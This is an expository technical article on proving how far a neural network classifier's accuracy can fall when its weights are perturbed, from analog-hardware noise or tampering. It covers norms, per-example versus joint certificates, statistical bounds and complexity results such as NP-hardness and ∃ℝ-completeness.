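# Certifying worst-case accuracy when a neural network's weights are perturbed

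## The question: how far accuracy can fall when weights move

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as an image, into a class label through a series of multiplications and additions. The multipliers are the network's weights. Training sets them, and most later testing treats them as fixed, although the weights in a device often differ slightly from the trained ones. Certification against weight perturbations means trying to prove that a trained network's accuracy on a test set stays above a stated value for every change to its weights up to a stated size. There are infinitely many such changes, so a proof has to cover them all together instead of testing them one at a time.

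### Who asks

Makers of analog hardware perhaps have the most direct interest in this question. A compute-in-memory accelerator stores each weight as a physical property of a memory device, usually its conductance, and multiplies inside the memory. Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* that the device does not take exactly the value written to it, its conductance drifts, and reading it adds noise. A manufacturer can measure each device after writing and rewrite it until the error falls below a limit. This is slow and uses energy, but the limit gives the "stated size" a physical meaning.

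*ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites bit-level failures in digital accelerators alongside the analog imperfections, as well as attacks that deliberately alter stored weights. One such attack slightly changes the weights of a single layer so that the network mislabels a few chosen images but labels the others as before. Designers also change weights when they quantise a network, rounding its weights to a small set of values to save memory.

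Two other groups care about weight changes that someone else makes, or that they will make themselves later. The owner of a watermarked model has trained it to give particular answers on secret inputs and wants those answers to survive tampering. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) formalises, among other questions, whether a thief can remove the watermark from a stolen copy. Teams that update a model after approval face the same problem, because fine-tuning also changes the weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) starts from the accuracy that the old task requires, finds a large region of weight space where that accuracy provably holds, and pushes any proposed update back into that region. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the idea to control policies learned by trial and error, using a box around the original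 weights whose width can differ from weight to weight.

### Networks, scores and margins

In a feedforward network the computation runs through a sequence of layers with no loops. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, write one layer as two steps. The layer takes the vector z that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b, the biases. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result. The usual choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero:

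ReLU(t) = max(t, 0)

The last layer yields one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. (Many networks convert scores to probabilities at the end, but the conversion preserves their order and so does not affect the prediction.)

For a test example whose correct class is known, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction is correct if the margin is positive. A margin of zero is a tie, which Zubair and colleagues cautiously count as an error. Some work compares the correct class with one other class at a time. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) calls each difference in score a pairwise margin, and the margin defined here is the smallest of them.

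### Measuring a change to the weights

Write all the trained weights in one long list W. These are the nominal weights, and a weight perturbation is a list of the same length that someone or something adds to them. A norm gives the perturbation a size, and three norms are common:

- the largest-entry norm (ℓ∞), the biggest absolute change to any single weight;
- the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
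- the sum norm (ℓ1), the sum of the absolute changes.

The perturbation (0.3, −0.4) has size 0.4 in the largest-entry norm, 0.5 in the Euclidean norm and 0.7 in the sum norm. The weight ball B(W, e) of radius e contains all weight vectors within a distance e of W. With the largest-entry norm the ball is a box, so each weight can vary over its own interval of width 2e, regardless of the other weights. The Euclidean norm gives a round ball. The sum norm gives a pointed one, in which a large change to one weight leaves little room for changes to the others.

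The three norms give very different sizes when a network has millions of weights. If each of a million weights moves by 0.01, the perturbation has size 0.01 in the largest-entry norm, 10 in the Euclidean norm and 10,000 in the sum norm, so a radius means little without its norm. The box is the natural model when each device or memory cell has its own error limit. Tsai and colleagues use it with a separate radius for each layer. Some analyses perturb only one layer, and some keep the biases fixed, so their guarantees cover only the parameters they allow to vary.

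### Worst-case accuracy

Take a fixed test set of N examples and let A(V) be the accuracy of the network with weights V, the number of examples with a positive margin divided by N. Then

worst-case accuracy: WA(e) = the minimum of A(V) over all V in B(W, e)

accuracy drop: A(W) − WA(e)

If the nominal accuracy is 97% and the worst-case accuracy at some radius is 90%, the drop is 7 percentage points. Qin and colleagues state the same minimisation using the number of correctly classified test inputs instead of the share. They look for the weight error within the write limit that makes this number smallest. The same perturbed weights apply to every test input, so the worst case cannot use a different error for each image.

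Most proofs work on one example at a time. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formulates this as minimising the margin over the box. If the smallest margin is positive, the example stays correctly classified for every weight vector in the box, and a proof of this is called a per-example certificate. The example's exact radius is the largest radius at which the smallest margin stays positive. The certified accuracy, which is the share of test examples with a certificate, never exceeds WA(e) but can be lower, because different examples may fail at different weight vectors.

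A guarantee about WA(e) applies only to the N test examples, and it needs no statistical bound. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues want a guarantee about the distribution those examples came from, so they must add a statistical bound, which has some probability of failure.

### An example with three weights

A very small network illustrates an exact answer. It has an input of 1, no biases, and a single hidden unit that computes h = ReLU(w) with w = 1. The class scores are 2h for the correct class and h for the other, so the nominal margin is 2 − 1 = 1.

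Now let every weight move by at most e. Call the two output weights p (nominally 2) and q (nominally 1). The margin is

(p − q) × ReLU(w)

The first factor is smallest when p falls to 2 − e and q rises to 1 + e, which gives 1 − 2e. The second is smallest when w falls to 1 − e. These choices concern different weights, so they do not get in each other's way, and as long as e is at most 0.5 neither factor is negative. The smallest product is therefore the product of the smallest factors:

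smallest margin = (1 − e)(1 − 2e), for e up to 0.5

At e = 0.1 the smallest margin is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It reaches zero at e = 0.5, where both scores equal 0.75. Every smaller box is safe and the box of radius 0.5 contains a tie, so the exact radius is 0.5. Beyond that radius the first factor can turn negative, and a larger h then lowers the margin further. The smallest margin becomes (1 − 2e)(1 + e), which is −0.32 at e = 0.6.

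The same network has a different exact radius in each norm. The prediction fails when p no longer exceeds q, or when w drops to zero or below. Changing p and q by 0.5 each closes the gap between them, and this perturbation has size 0.5 in the largest-entry norm, about 0.71 in the Euclidean norm and 1 in the sum norm. Reducing w to zero takes a change of 1 in any of the three norms, which is never smaller, so those three sizes are the exact radii.

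### Changed inputs and random noise

Most work on neural network verification considers changes to the inputs and keeps the weights fixed. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give a typical definition, in which a network is robust at an input if every input within a given distance receives the same correct label. The field's annual competition mostly uses problems of this kind. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) illustrate a single task with a classifier of handwritten digits, one image, a limit on how far the image may change, and a time limit for the tool.

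In the three-weight network, if the weights stay at their nominal values and the input varies between 1 − e and 1 + e, the smallest margin is 1 − e. The exact radius is therefore 1, twice the radius for weight changes. A changed input is multiplied by known weights, but when the weights change, an uncertain output weight multiplies an uncertain hidden value. This also makes the margin bilinear, meaning that it contains products of two unknowns. Wurm uses this difference to separate the two families of problems.

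Average accuracy under random noise is another quantity, which an engineer estimates by drawing many random perturbations, measuring accuracy after each and taking the mean. Suppose that each weight in the small network moves by an independent random amount, uniform between −e and e. The prediction fails only in one corner of the box, where p has fallen by nearly e and q has risen by nearly e.

| Radius e | Smallest margin in the box | Share of random draws that fail |
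|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.51 | −0.03 | about 0.02% |
| 0.6 | −0.32 | about 1.4% |

At e = 0.51, roughly one draw in 5,200 fails, so a thousand draws would most likely include no failures, even though the worst-case accuracy on this example is zero. The gap between random and worst-case perturbations grows with the number of weights. If a unit sums 1,000 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by its own weight, the worst perturbation in the box shifts the sum by 1,000e. Independent uniform noise shifts it by only about 18e (one standard deviation), because most of the random changes cancel.

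Qin and colleagues report this effect on realistic networks, citing a worst-case combination of weight errors, each within its limit, that drives the error rate close to 100%. Random sampling misses such failures by a wide margin even after 100,000 runs, long after the average appears to have settled. The underlying search comes from Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*. They also found that methods for raising average accuracy under device noise do little for the worst case.

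One could fairly object that such a rare combination will never occur in a real chip. Qin and colleagues partly agree, and as an engineering target they prefer a percentile, such as the accuracy that 99% of noisy chips reach. That seems reasonable where the errors are independent and random, but it does not protect against an attacker, who has no reason to choose weights at random.

### What a search can show and what a proof can show

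Suppose that somebody searches the weight ball, by gradient descent for instance, and finds a weight vector V at which accuracy is 62%. Worst-case accuracy is then at most 62%. It may be far lower, since the search may have missed something worse. A certificate bounds it from the other side:

certified accuracy ≤ WA(e) ≤ A(V), for every V in the ball

When the lower and upper bounds meet, the worst-case accuracy is known exactly. Since accuracy cannot go below zero, a search that finds a perturbation with near-zero accuracy is almost enough by itself to determine the worst case, as in the analog hardware results. A search that finds no large drop does not rule one out.

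A method that claims to give proofs is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it decides every case given enough time. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives nearly the same definitions but also requires a sound method's counterexamples to be genuine. For the three-weight network, the rule "certify whenever e is below 0.2" is sound but not complete, because it doesn't certify the safe boxes between 0.2 and 0.5. The rule "certify whenever e is below 0.6" is unsound. The formula (1 − e)(1 − 2e) gives a test that is both sound and complete, but only for this network.

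Larger networks rarely allow such a formula, and most practical methods give up completeness. They replace the true set of possible outputs with a simpler set that contains it, called a relaxation. If the larger set contains no wrong prediction, neither does the true set. Otherwise, the method returns "unknown", because the wrong prediction may lie in the part that the relaxation added. These methods produce a certified radius, which is at most the exact radius.

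Soundness is hard to check because a false certificate may go unnoticed until someone finds the counterexample it missed, whereas a false claim of violation can be exposed by running the network on the supposed counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks that contain planted counterexamples and were trained so that ordinary attacks would not find them, so a verifier that certifies one of these cases has a bug. The competition discourages incorrect answers by deducting 150 points for each one, compared with the 10 points it awards for a correct answer.

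Proofs usually concern an idealised network that computes without rounding error, but real hardware rounds at every step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that a proof about the ideal network need not hold for the deployed one, and describes a deployment in which the predicted class flips. A certificate for a weight ball can cover some of this discrepancy, because a rounding error in a stored weight is itself a small weight perturbation, and Zubair and colleagues show how to model it as one. The certificate does not cover rounding in the additions and multiplications, because that rounding does not change the weights.

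## Accuracy over a test set and the limits of one test per example

Per-example tests allow each example to be misclassified at a different setting of the weights, whereas worst-case accuracy uses one setting for the whole test set. Certified accuracy can therefore be far below worst-case accuracy, but never above it.

The proof is short. Suppose that the network with weights V, somewhere in the weight ball, misclassifies example i. Then V is a counterexample to any certificate for i, so a sound method has not certified i. All the errors at V are thus among the uncertified examples. This holds for every V in the ball, including the worst one:

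largest number of errors at a single V ≤ number of uncertified examples

Dividing both sides by N and subtracting from 1 gives certified accuracy ≤ WA(e).

An incomplete method widens the gap because it leaves some safe examples uncertified. A complete method removes only that part of the gap. If a complete method certifies 9,000 of 10,000 examples, each of the other 1,000 is misclassified at some weight vector in the ball. Worst-case accuracy is then between 90% and 99.99%, and the exact value depends on how many of the 1,000 examples a single weight vector can misclassify.

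A change to the weights ordinarily applies to every test example, whereas an attacker who changes inputs can usually tailor the change to each image. The per-example count is therefore the right quantity for most input attacks. The exception is a universal perturbation, a single change that the attacker adds to every input. In *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) define worst-case accuracy under such perturbations with the same formula as WA(e), except that the minimum runs over shared input changes. They point out that the per-example count remains valid in this case but is too conservative. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) makes the corresponding change to training by minimising the worst average loss that one shared perturbation can cause.

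### The exact test for a linear classifier

Linear classifiers show the gap without approximation error, because each example has an exact test. Suppose there are two classes and one weight vector w. The first class scores w·x, the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and the second scores zero. If we reverse the sign of x for examples of the second class, the margin is w·x for every example.

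A weight perturbation d changes the margin by d·x. The largest fall that a perturbation of size e can cause is e times the dual norm of x, written ‖x‖*:

smallest margin in the ball = w·x − e‖x‖*

The dual norm ‖x‖* depends on the shape of the ball. For the box, it is the sum of the absolute entries of x, since every weight can move by e in its most harmful direction. For the Euclidean ball, it is the Euclidean length of x. For the sum norm, it is the largest absolute entry, because the most damaging choice uses the whole radius on one weight. An example has a certificate exactly when w·x > e‖x‖*, and its exact radius is w·x divided by ‖x‖*. With x = (3, −4) and a margin of 5, the radii are about 0.71 in the box, 1 in the Euclidean ball and 1.25 in the sum norm.

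The test needs a small correction for a classifier with a separate weight vector for each class, because a perturbation can lower the correct class's score and raise another's at the same time. The margin between two classes then falls by at most 2e‖x‖* in the box, √2·e‖x‖* in the Euclidean ball and e‖x‖* in the sum norm. Tsai and colleagues derive the box version for the final layer of a deep network, where x is the output of the layer before it. If only the final layer's weights change, the network behaves as a linear classifier and the test is still exact.

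### One hundred points

Let the test set consist of 100 vectors in 100 dimensions, where example i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Every nominal weight equals 0.9e, where e is the radius. The margin of example i is the weight w_i, so all 100 examples are correct at the nominal weights, with margin 0.9e.

A unit vector has dual norm 1 in all three cases, so the test compares 0.9e with e and fails for every example. Certified accuracy is 0% in all three balls, and no per-example method could raise it, because each example is misclassified at some weight vector in each ball.

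Worst-case accuracy is 0% for the box but 99% for the Euclidean and sum-norm balls. To cause an error on example i, a perturbation has to lower w_i by at least 0.9e. A perturbation in the box can do this to all 100 weights at once. Lowering even two weights by 0.9e takes a perturbation with Euclidean norm √2 × 0.9e, about 1.27e, and sum norm 1.8e, which is outside both balls. A perturbation in either ball can therefore cause at most one error.

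When the nominal weights are smaller, a smaller perturbation can make several examples fail at once. If each nominal weight is s times the radius, a Euclidean ball allows k simultaneous errors when s√k ≤ 1, and a sum-norm ball does when sk ≤ 1.

| Nominal weight ÷ radius | Certified accuracy (all three balls) | WA, box | WA, Euclidean ball | WA, sum norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 99% | 99% |
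| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 56% | 94% |
| 0.09 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 89% |

The per-example count is not always exact in a box. It is exact for the 100 examples because they use different weights, which a box lets move independently. When examples share weights, a perturbation that causes an error on one can prevent an error on another. The two examples (1, 1) and (−1, 1) conflict in this way when the nominal weights are (0, 1.5) and the box has radius 1. Both margins are 1.5 and both dual norms are 2, so neither example has a certificate. But an error on the first requires a low first weight, and an error on the second requires a high one. The two margins always add up to twice the second weight, which is at least 0.5, so they cannot both be zero or less. Certified accuracy is therefore 0%, although worst-case accuracy is 50%.

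Gaps of this kind also occur on real data. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) considered all linear classifiers whose training error is within a small tolerance of the best achievable. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one of these classifiers, and discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions change under a single one. On the COMPAS re-arrest data, with a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%, so a single classifier could produce well under half of the changes included in ambiguity. These classifiers are limited by their training error rather than their distance from a given set of weights, and both measures count changed predictions rather than errors. But as in the 100-point example, one measure allows a different choice for each person, while the other requires the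 same choice for everyone.

### Ruling out joint failures

Combining the certified radii of individual examples does not improve the bound over counting the examples one by one. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) considers models that make many predictions from one input, and calls the one-by-one count the "naïve collective certificate" because it ignores that the attacker must choose a single input. When each prediction's certificate is a ball around the same centre, combining them can give the same result as the naive count. For weights, this is because a weight vector at distance e from the nominal weights lies outside every certified ball of radius less than e, so the radii alone cannot rule out that it misclassifies all of those examples at once.

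A better bound has to use the direction in which each example fails. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, do this for shared input changes, and for linear classifiers their formula carries over to weights directly. Choose non-negative shares λ1, …, λk that add up to 1. If k examples all fail at some V, their margins there are all zero or negative, and so is the weighted average of the margins. That average is the margin of the averaged example, so the dual-norm test applies to it:

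if λ1(w·x1) + … + λk(w·xk) > e‖λ1x1 + … + λkxk‖*, the k examples never all fail together

For two of the 100 unit vectors, with both shares at ½, the left side is 0.9e. The right side is smaller in the Euclidean ball (about 0.71e) and in the sum norm (0.5e), which proves that the two examples share no failure. In the box, the right side is e, so the test correctly fails to rule out a shared failure. The conflicting pair (1, 1) and (−1, 1) averages to (0, 1), which makes the left side 1.5 and the right side 1, so the test succeeds even in a box. For linear classifiers, convex duality guarantees that suitable shares exist whenever the examples share no failure.

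In a deep network the margin is not linear, so Banerjee and Singh replace each margin with a linear lower bound. They tested four pairings of a network with two images. Tightening the bounds jointly ruled out any single perturbation that harms both images in all four cases, while tightening them separately for each image never did. They also point out that a verifier that is complete for single examples is still incomplete for joint questions, because it treats each example in isolation.

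Encoding the examples jointly makes the optimisation problem larger. An exact encoding can need a whole-number variable for every ReLU on every example, and the solving time may grow exponentially with the number of these variables. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by first computing linear bounds, then solving a mixed-integer program (a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) over those bounds. The program's size depends on the number of examples and classes but not on the size of the network. Banerjee and Singh build on this scheme and report gains over it of up to 16.5% in certified shared-perturbation accuracy on handwritten digits and up to 22% on small colour photographs. They worked with only 20 and 10 images at a time, and their method does not scale to networks for large image collections such as ImageNet.

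For a large test set, splitting it into small batches and averaging their worst-case accuracies still gives a lower bound on WA(e), because choosing the worst weights separately for each batch can only lower the average. Batches of one example give the certified accuracy that a complete test would find, and a single batch of N gives WA(e) itself. For the 100 points in the Euclidean ball, batches of 2 give 50%, but batches of 20 already give 95%, close to the 99% for the full set.

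### Why the joint count is hard even for linear classifiers

The per-example test for a linear classifier takes one pass over the entries of x, but a comparably fast method for WA(e) is unlikely to exist. This follows from a theorem about the Open Hemisphere problem: given vectors P1, …, Pn, find a vector x that makes x·Pi > 0 for as many i as possible. Johnson and Preparata (1978), in *The densest hemisphere problem*, motivate it with an example in which each of n voters has a vector of preferences on d issues, and the task is to find a position that as many voters as possible would support. They prove that the yes-or-no version (can x reach a count of at least M?) is NP-complete, so a method that always solved it in polynomial time would also solve a large class of famous problems for which nobody has found such a method.

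The theorem is about directions, but a short derivation connects it to weight balls. Each Pi becomes a test example with one extra entry, (Pi, −c), where c is a small positive number. The nominal weights are zero except on the extra entry, where the weight is −2e. Every margin is then 2ec, so the nominal weights classify every example correctly.

Now perturb the first d weights by −x and the last one by t. The margin of example i becomes

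−x·Pi + c(2e − t)

Within the ball, t is at most e, so the second term stays positive. (The nominal weight on the extra entry has to be larger than the radius to ensure this.) An error therefore requires x·Pi > 0, so each error corresponds to a point Pi in the open hemisphere around x. The number of errors that any weight vector in the ball can cause is at most the largest number of points in any open hemisphere.

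It remains to show that some weight vector causes that many. Set t = 0, so that example i fails once x·Pi reaches 2ec. For a fixed c this does not work for every direction x, because a point near the edge of the hemisphere can have a tiny inner product with x. One suitable x for the densest hemisphere is enough, however. Johnson and Preparata observe that a linear program yields a solution whose coordinates take only polynomially many digits to write. Their hard instances use only the coordinates −4, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 4, which makes an explicit bound possible. By Cramer's rule, some x satisfies x·Pi ≥ 1 for every point in the hemisphere, with no coordinate larger than d!·4^d. Shrinking that x until it fits in the ball still leaves every inner product at or above e/(d·d!·4^d), and so

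c = 1/(2d·d!·4^d)

is small enough in all three norms. The number is minute, but writing it down takes only on the order of d·log d digits. With this choice,

WA(e) = 1 − (number of points in the densest open hemisphere)/n

A fast exact method for worst-case accuracy would thus solve the hemisphere problem as well, so computing WA(e) is NP-hard for linear classifiers.

This holds only if the number of weights is part of the input. When the number of weights d is fixed, Johnson and Preparata give an algorithm whose running time on n examples grows as n^(d−1)·log n, which they consider attractive when d is about 4 or less. The examples divide the space of directions into regions where the count is constant, and the algorithm searches those regions. With 1,000 examples and ten weights, n^(d−1) is 10^27.

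For linear classifiers, it remains easy to check whether worst-case accuracy is 100% or can fall to 0%. The dual-norm test settles the first question. The second is a convex problem because the weight vectors that misclassify a given example form a half-space, so one only has to check whether all the half-spaces and the ball share a point. Between these extremes, the problem is difficult because one must choose which subset of examples should fail. In deep networks, even checking a single example is hard, for a different reason.

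Exact answers may still be possible on particular test sets, even though the problem is NP-hard. Marx and colleagues computed both of their counts with mixed-integer programs on data sets with around 20 features and between 5,380 and 114,522 examples, allowing up to six hours for each count. If time runs out, the solver still returns an upper and a lower bound. For worst-case accuracy, that lower bound is a sound guarantee, and it may exceed the certified accuracy. Certificates based on random noise instead treat accuracy on the whole test set as one function of the weights.

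### From the test set to unseen data

Suppose that the test examples are independent draws from the distribution the network will meet in use, and that nobody used them to choose the network, the radius or the certification method. Each example then either has a certificate or does not, independently of the others. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such yes-or-no results can lie from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − η over the draw of n examples,

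certifiable share of the distribution ≥ certified accuracy − √(ln(1/η)/(2n))

For 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, η is 0.01 and the deduction is about 1.5 percentage points. A certified accuracy of 90% on the test set therefore guarantees at least about 88.5% on the distribution. The guarantee covers all weight vectors in the ball at once, because the network classifies a certified example correctly at every one of them.

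*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses the same step for certificates against random input changes. It uses ln(2/η) instead of ln(1/η), which would give 88.4% here, and adds a further factor to account for certificates that hold only with high probability. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution would give about 89.3%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a result a little under one point lower, but its formula is simple.

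The joint minimum on a sample appears to need a stronger argument, since the weights that attain it depend on the sample. The usual tool for such cases is uniform convergence, a proof that accuracy on the sample is close to accuracy on the distribution for all weight vectors in the ball simultaneously. Such proofs tend to give large deductions for networks with many weights. However, Zeng and colleagues show, for shared input changes, that a lower bound does not need one, and their argument works for weights too. Let V* be the weight vector in the ball with the lowest accuracy on the distribution. It does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to V* alone. The sample minimum cannot exceed the sample accuracy at V*, which gives, with the same probability,

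lowest accuracy on the distribution ≥ sample minimum − √(ln(1/η)/(2n))

Zeng and colleagues use a slightly different concentration bound, which also subtracts about 1.5 points for 10,000 examples. Uniform convergence is needed only for the opposite claim, that the sample minimum is not much lower than the true minimum.

Any sound lower bound can replace the sample minimum, including an average over batches. If certifying examples jointly in batches raised the bound from 90% to 96%, the guarantee for unseen data would rise from 88.5% to 94.5%. The deduction still depends on the total number of examples. At 99% confidence, it would be about 34 points for a single batch of 20 images, but 1.5 points for 500 such batches together.

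None of this applies to the training examples, because training has adapted the weights to them. Tsai and colleagues address that case with a bound that holds uniformly over a class of networks. It is based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, and its deduction grows with products of the norms of the weight matrices. The bound limits the probability that a new example fails for some weights in the box. Those weights can differ from one example to the next, so even a tight version would have the same gap between certified and worst-case accuracy.

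## Why exact verification is computationally hard

For a linear classifier, one formula determines whether a test example has a certificate. For a deep network, this is hard to determine exactly, even for a single example. The certificate question is whether the margin stays positive for every weight vector in the ball. The fault question is whether some weight vector in the ball brings the margin to zero or below. The two questions have opposite answers, so an exact method for one also answers the other. The difficulty depends on which weights may vary and whether uncertain weights multiply one another.

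### Questions with short proofs

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how quickly the work needed to answer them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

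The standard example is 3-SAT. A formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with three literals (a literal is a variable or its negation). The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Such an assignment is a short proof that the answer is "yes", since anyone can check each clause. Nobody knows a way to give a comparably short proof for every formula that has no such assignment. The class co-NP contains the questions whose "no" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly. If a bad weight vector is always short enough to write down and quick to check, the fault question is in NP and the certificate question is in co-NP.

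A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Researchers usually prove hardness with a reduction, a polynomial-time translation of each instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method, though nobody has proved it.

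The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class ∃ℝ contains every problem that reduces to it, and ∀ℝ contains the complementary problems, which ask whether such a statement holds for all real values. ∃ℝ includes all of NP because polynomials can encode true and false: the equation x(1 − x) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1. Researchers generally expect ∃ℝ to be larger than NP, but this is unproved.

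The two classes differ because a solution in real numbers may have no short description. The only positive solution to xy = 1 and y = 2x is x = 1/√2 and y = √2, and neither number has a finite decimal expansion. Rational solutions can also be too long to write out. For example, squaring ½ 30 times takes 30 short equations, but the result needs more than a billion binary digits.

### Uncertain biases already contain input verification

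Input perturbations of a ReLU network F can be expressed as bias perturbations by adding a layer before F. The new layer has one unit per input, identity weights and a bias vector b that is nominally zero. It maps a fixed input x to x + b, so F receives x unchanged at the nominal biases. If only b may vary, by at most e, the vectors F can receive are exactly those within distance e of x. A bad bias vector therefore exists exactly when there is a bad input to F within that distance. This holds in every norm. If the new layer must use ReLU, adding a constant to its biases can keep its outputs positive, and the next layer's biases can cancel the constant's effect.

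Certification against weight perturbations is thus at least as hard as ordinary input verification. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, show how hard that is by building a network from a 3-SAT formula. For a formula with n variables, the network has inputs x₁, …, xₙ between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It computes

y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − t_C)

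The second sum runs over the clauses, and t_C is the sum of the values of the three literals in clause C, where a variable has value xᵢ and its negation has value 1 − xᵢ. An absolute value takes two ReLU units, because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), so n variables and m clauses need 2n + m units in a single hidden layer.

The first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. At such a point, each false clause subtracts 1 and each true clause subtracts nothing. So y equals n/2 at a satisfying choice and is smaller everywhere else.

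This becomes a classification problem if the correct class has the constant score n/2 and the other class has the score y. At the nominal input, where every xᵢ is ½, y is 0 and the margin is n/2. The margin falls to zero somewhere in the box of radius ½ exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. Sälzer and Lange give the example (A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D), which has a nominal margin of 2. Raising the biases for B and D by ½ and lowering those for A and C by ½ makes all three clauses true and reduces the margin to zero.

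Katz, Barrett and colleagues had already claimed in *Reluplex* (2017) that input verification is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange agree but found two gaps in the proof. First, one component of the network built in the proof was meant to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, but it also accepted every input between them. Second, the argument that the problem is in NP did not limit the number of digits a bad input might need. Sälzer and Lange close the second gap by using a list of which ReLU units are on and which are off as the certificate instead. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a bad input with that pattern or rule one out in polynomial time.

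Restricting a network's weights or width does little to make exact verification easier. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias takes one of only three values (a negative number, zero and a positive number). Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) find in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that it remains NP-complete when no layer has more than four units, if the network can be deep.

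The on/off argument also applies when the weights of any single layer vary within a box. The input is fixed, so the values entering that layer are known and its output is linear in its weights. Once the ReLU states are fixed, a linear program can again check for a fault. The fault question therefore stays in NP, and the certificate question in co-NP, as long as only one layer varies.

Weight perturbations are sometimes easier than input perturbations. Consider a network with one hidden layer, a fixed input and a box in which every weight varies, and suppose that each weight serves only one connection. The hidden units have separate incoming weights, so their values vary over separate intervals, independently of each other. The margin over another class is a sum over the hidden units,

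Σ (p_k − q_k) h_k

plus a bias term, where h_k is the value of unit k and p_k and q_k are its weights to the two classes. No two terms share an uncertain weight, so, as in the three-weight example, the smallest sum is the sum of the smallest terms, each of which lies at the ends of its intervals. Input verification with one hidden layer is NP-complete, because there all the hidden units read the same uncertain inputs. With weights, the hardness begins at two hidden layers, the identity layer and the layer that encodes the formula.

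### Wurm's reduction from polynomial equations

When the weights of several layers vary, fixing the ReLU states no longer leaves a linear program, because uncertain weights multiply uncertain activations. The output of a chain of d uncertain layers is then a polynomial of degree d in the weights. Wurm shows that such products can make verification harder than any problem in NP (if ∃ℝ is larger than NP), even in networks with no ReLUs.

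Wurm's proof starts from a restricted system of equations that Abrahamsen, Miltzow and Seiferth proved complete for ∃ℝ. Each unknown lies in its own interval between ½ and 2, and every equation has the form a + b = c or a·b = 1. Wurm translates the system into a network of identity units, which output their weighted sum unchanged. The network has a single input, fixed at 1.

- A variable a becomes a weight on a connection from the input to a unit v_a. Since the input is 1, the unit outputs the weight itself, and the weight's box is the interval of the variable.
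- An inversion a·b = 1 becomes a new weight q that the network uses on two connections, with the interval of b as its box. On the connection from v_a to a unit m it gives m = q·v_a, and on the connection from the input to a unit o it gives o = q. Two conditions on the outputs, o = v_b and m = 1, then force q to equal b and a·b to equal 1.
- A sum a + b = c needs no new weight, only the output condition v_a + v_b = v_c.

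All other connections have a weight of exactly 1 and carry values forward to the output layer. Some weight vector in the box meets all the output conditions if and only if the equations have a solution, so the fault question is ∃ℝ-hard. It also belongs to ∃ℝ, because one can treat every weight and every unit's value as an unknown and write one polynomial equation per unit.

For example, the equations xy = 1 and x + x = y translate into a network with three uncertain weights, one for x, one for y and the shared weight q. The only weight vector that meets every output condition sets x to 1/√2 and both y and q to √2. These values are irrational, so no fault report with finitely many digits could state them exactly.

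For classification, a single condition on the margin is more useful than a list of equations. Wurm obtains one by adding ReLU units that sum the absolute errors of all the output conditions. In the example the sum is

h = |q − y| + |qx − 1| + |2x − y|

When the other class scores zero, the margin equals the correct class's score, h. This margin is never negative and is zero only at an exact solution, so the certificate question for ReLU networks is complete for ∀ℝ. Rounding the solution to x = 0.707 and y = q = 1.414 leaves a margin of about 0.0003, so the classifier is still correct at the rounded point.

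The hardness in this theorem comes entirely from the products of weights and activations. The usual sources of difficulty in verification are absent because the input is a single point and the basic construction has no units that switch on and off. When the weights are known, an identity network computes a linear function, and every verification problem that earlier work had classified for such networks is in P.

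Tightening the tolerance does not make the problem easier. For any fixed power c, it remains complete even when each weight in a network with P weights may move by at most 1/P^c, which is one millionth for 1,000 weights and c = 2. Wurm can make the tolerance this small because the equations he starts from stay hard when every unknown is confined to a very short interval. Knowing each unknown to six decimal places does not settle whether an exact solution exists, since a system can have near-solutions but no exact one.

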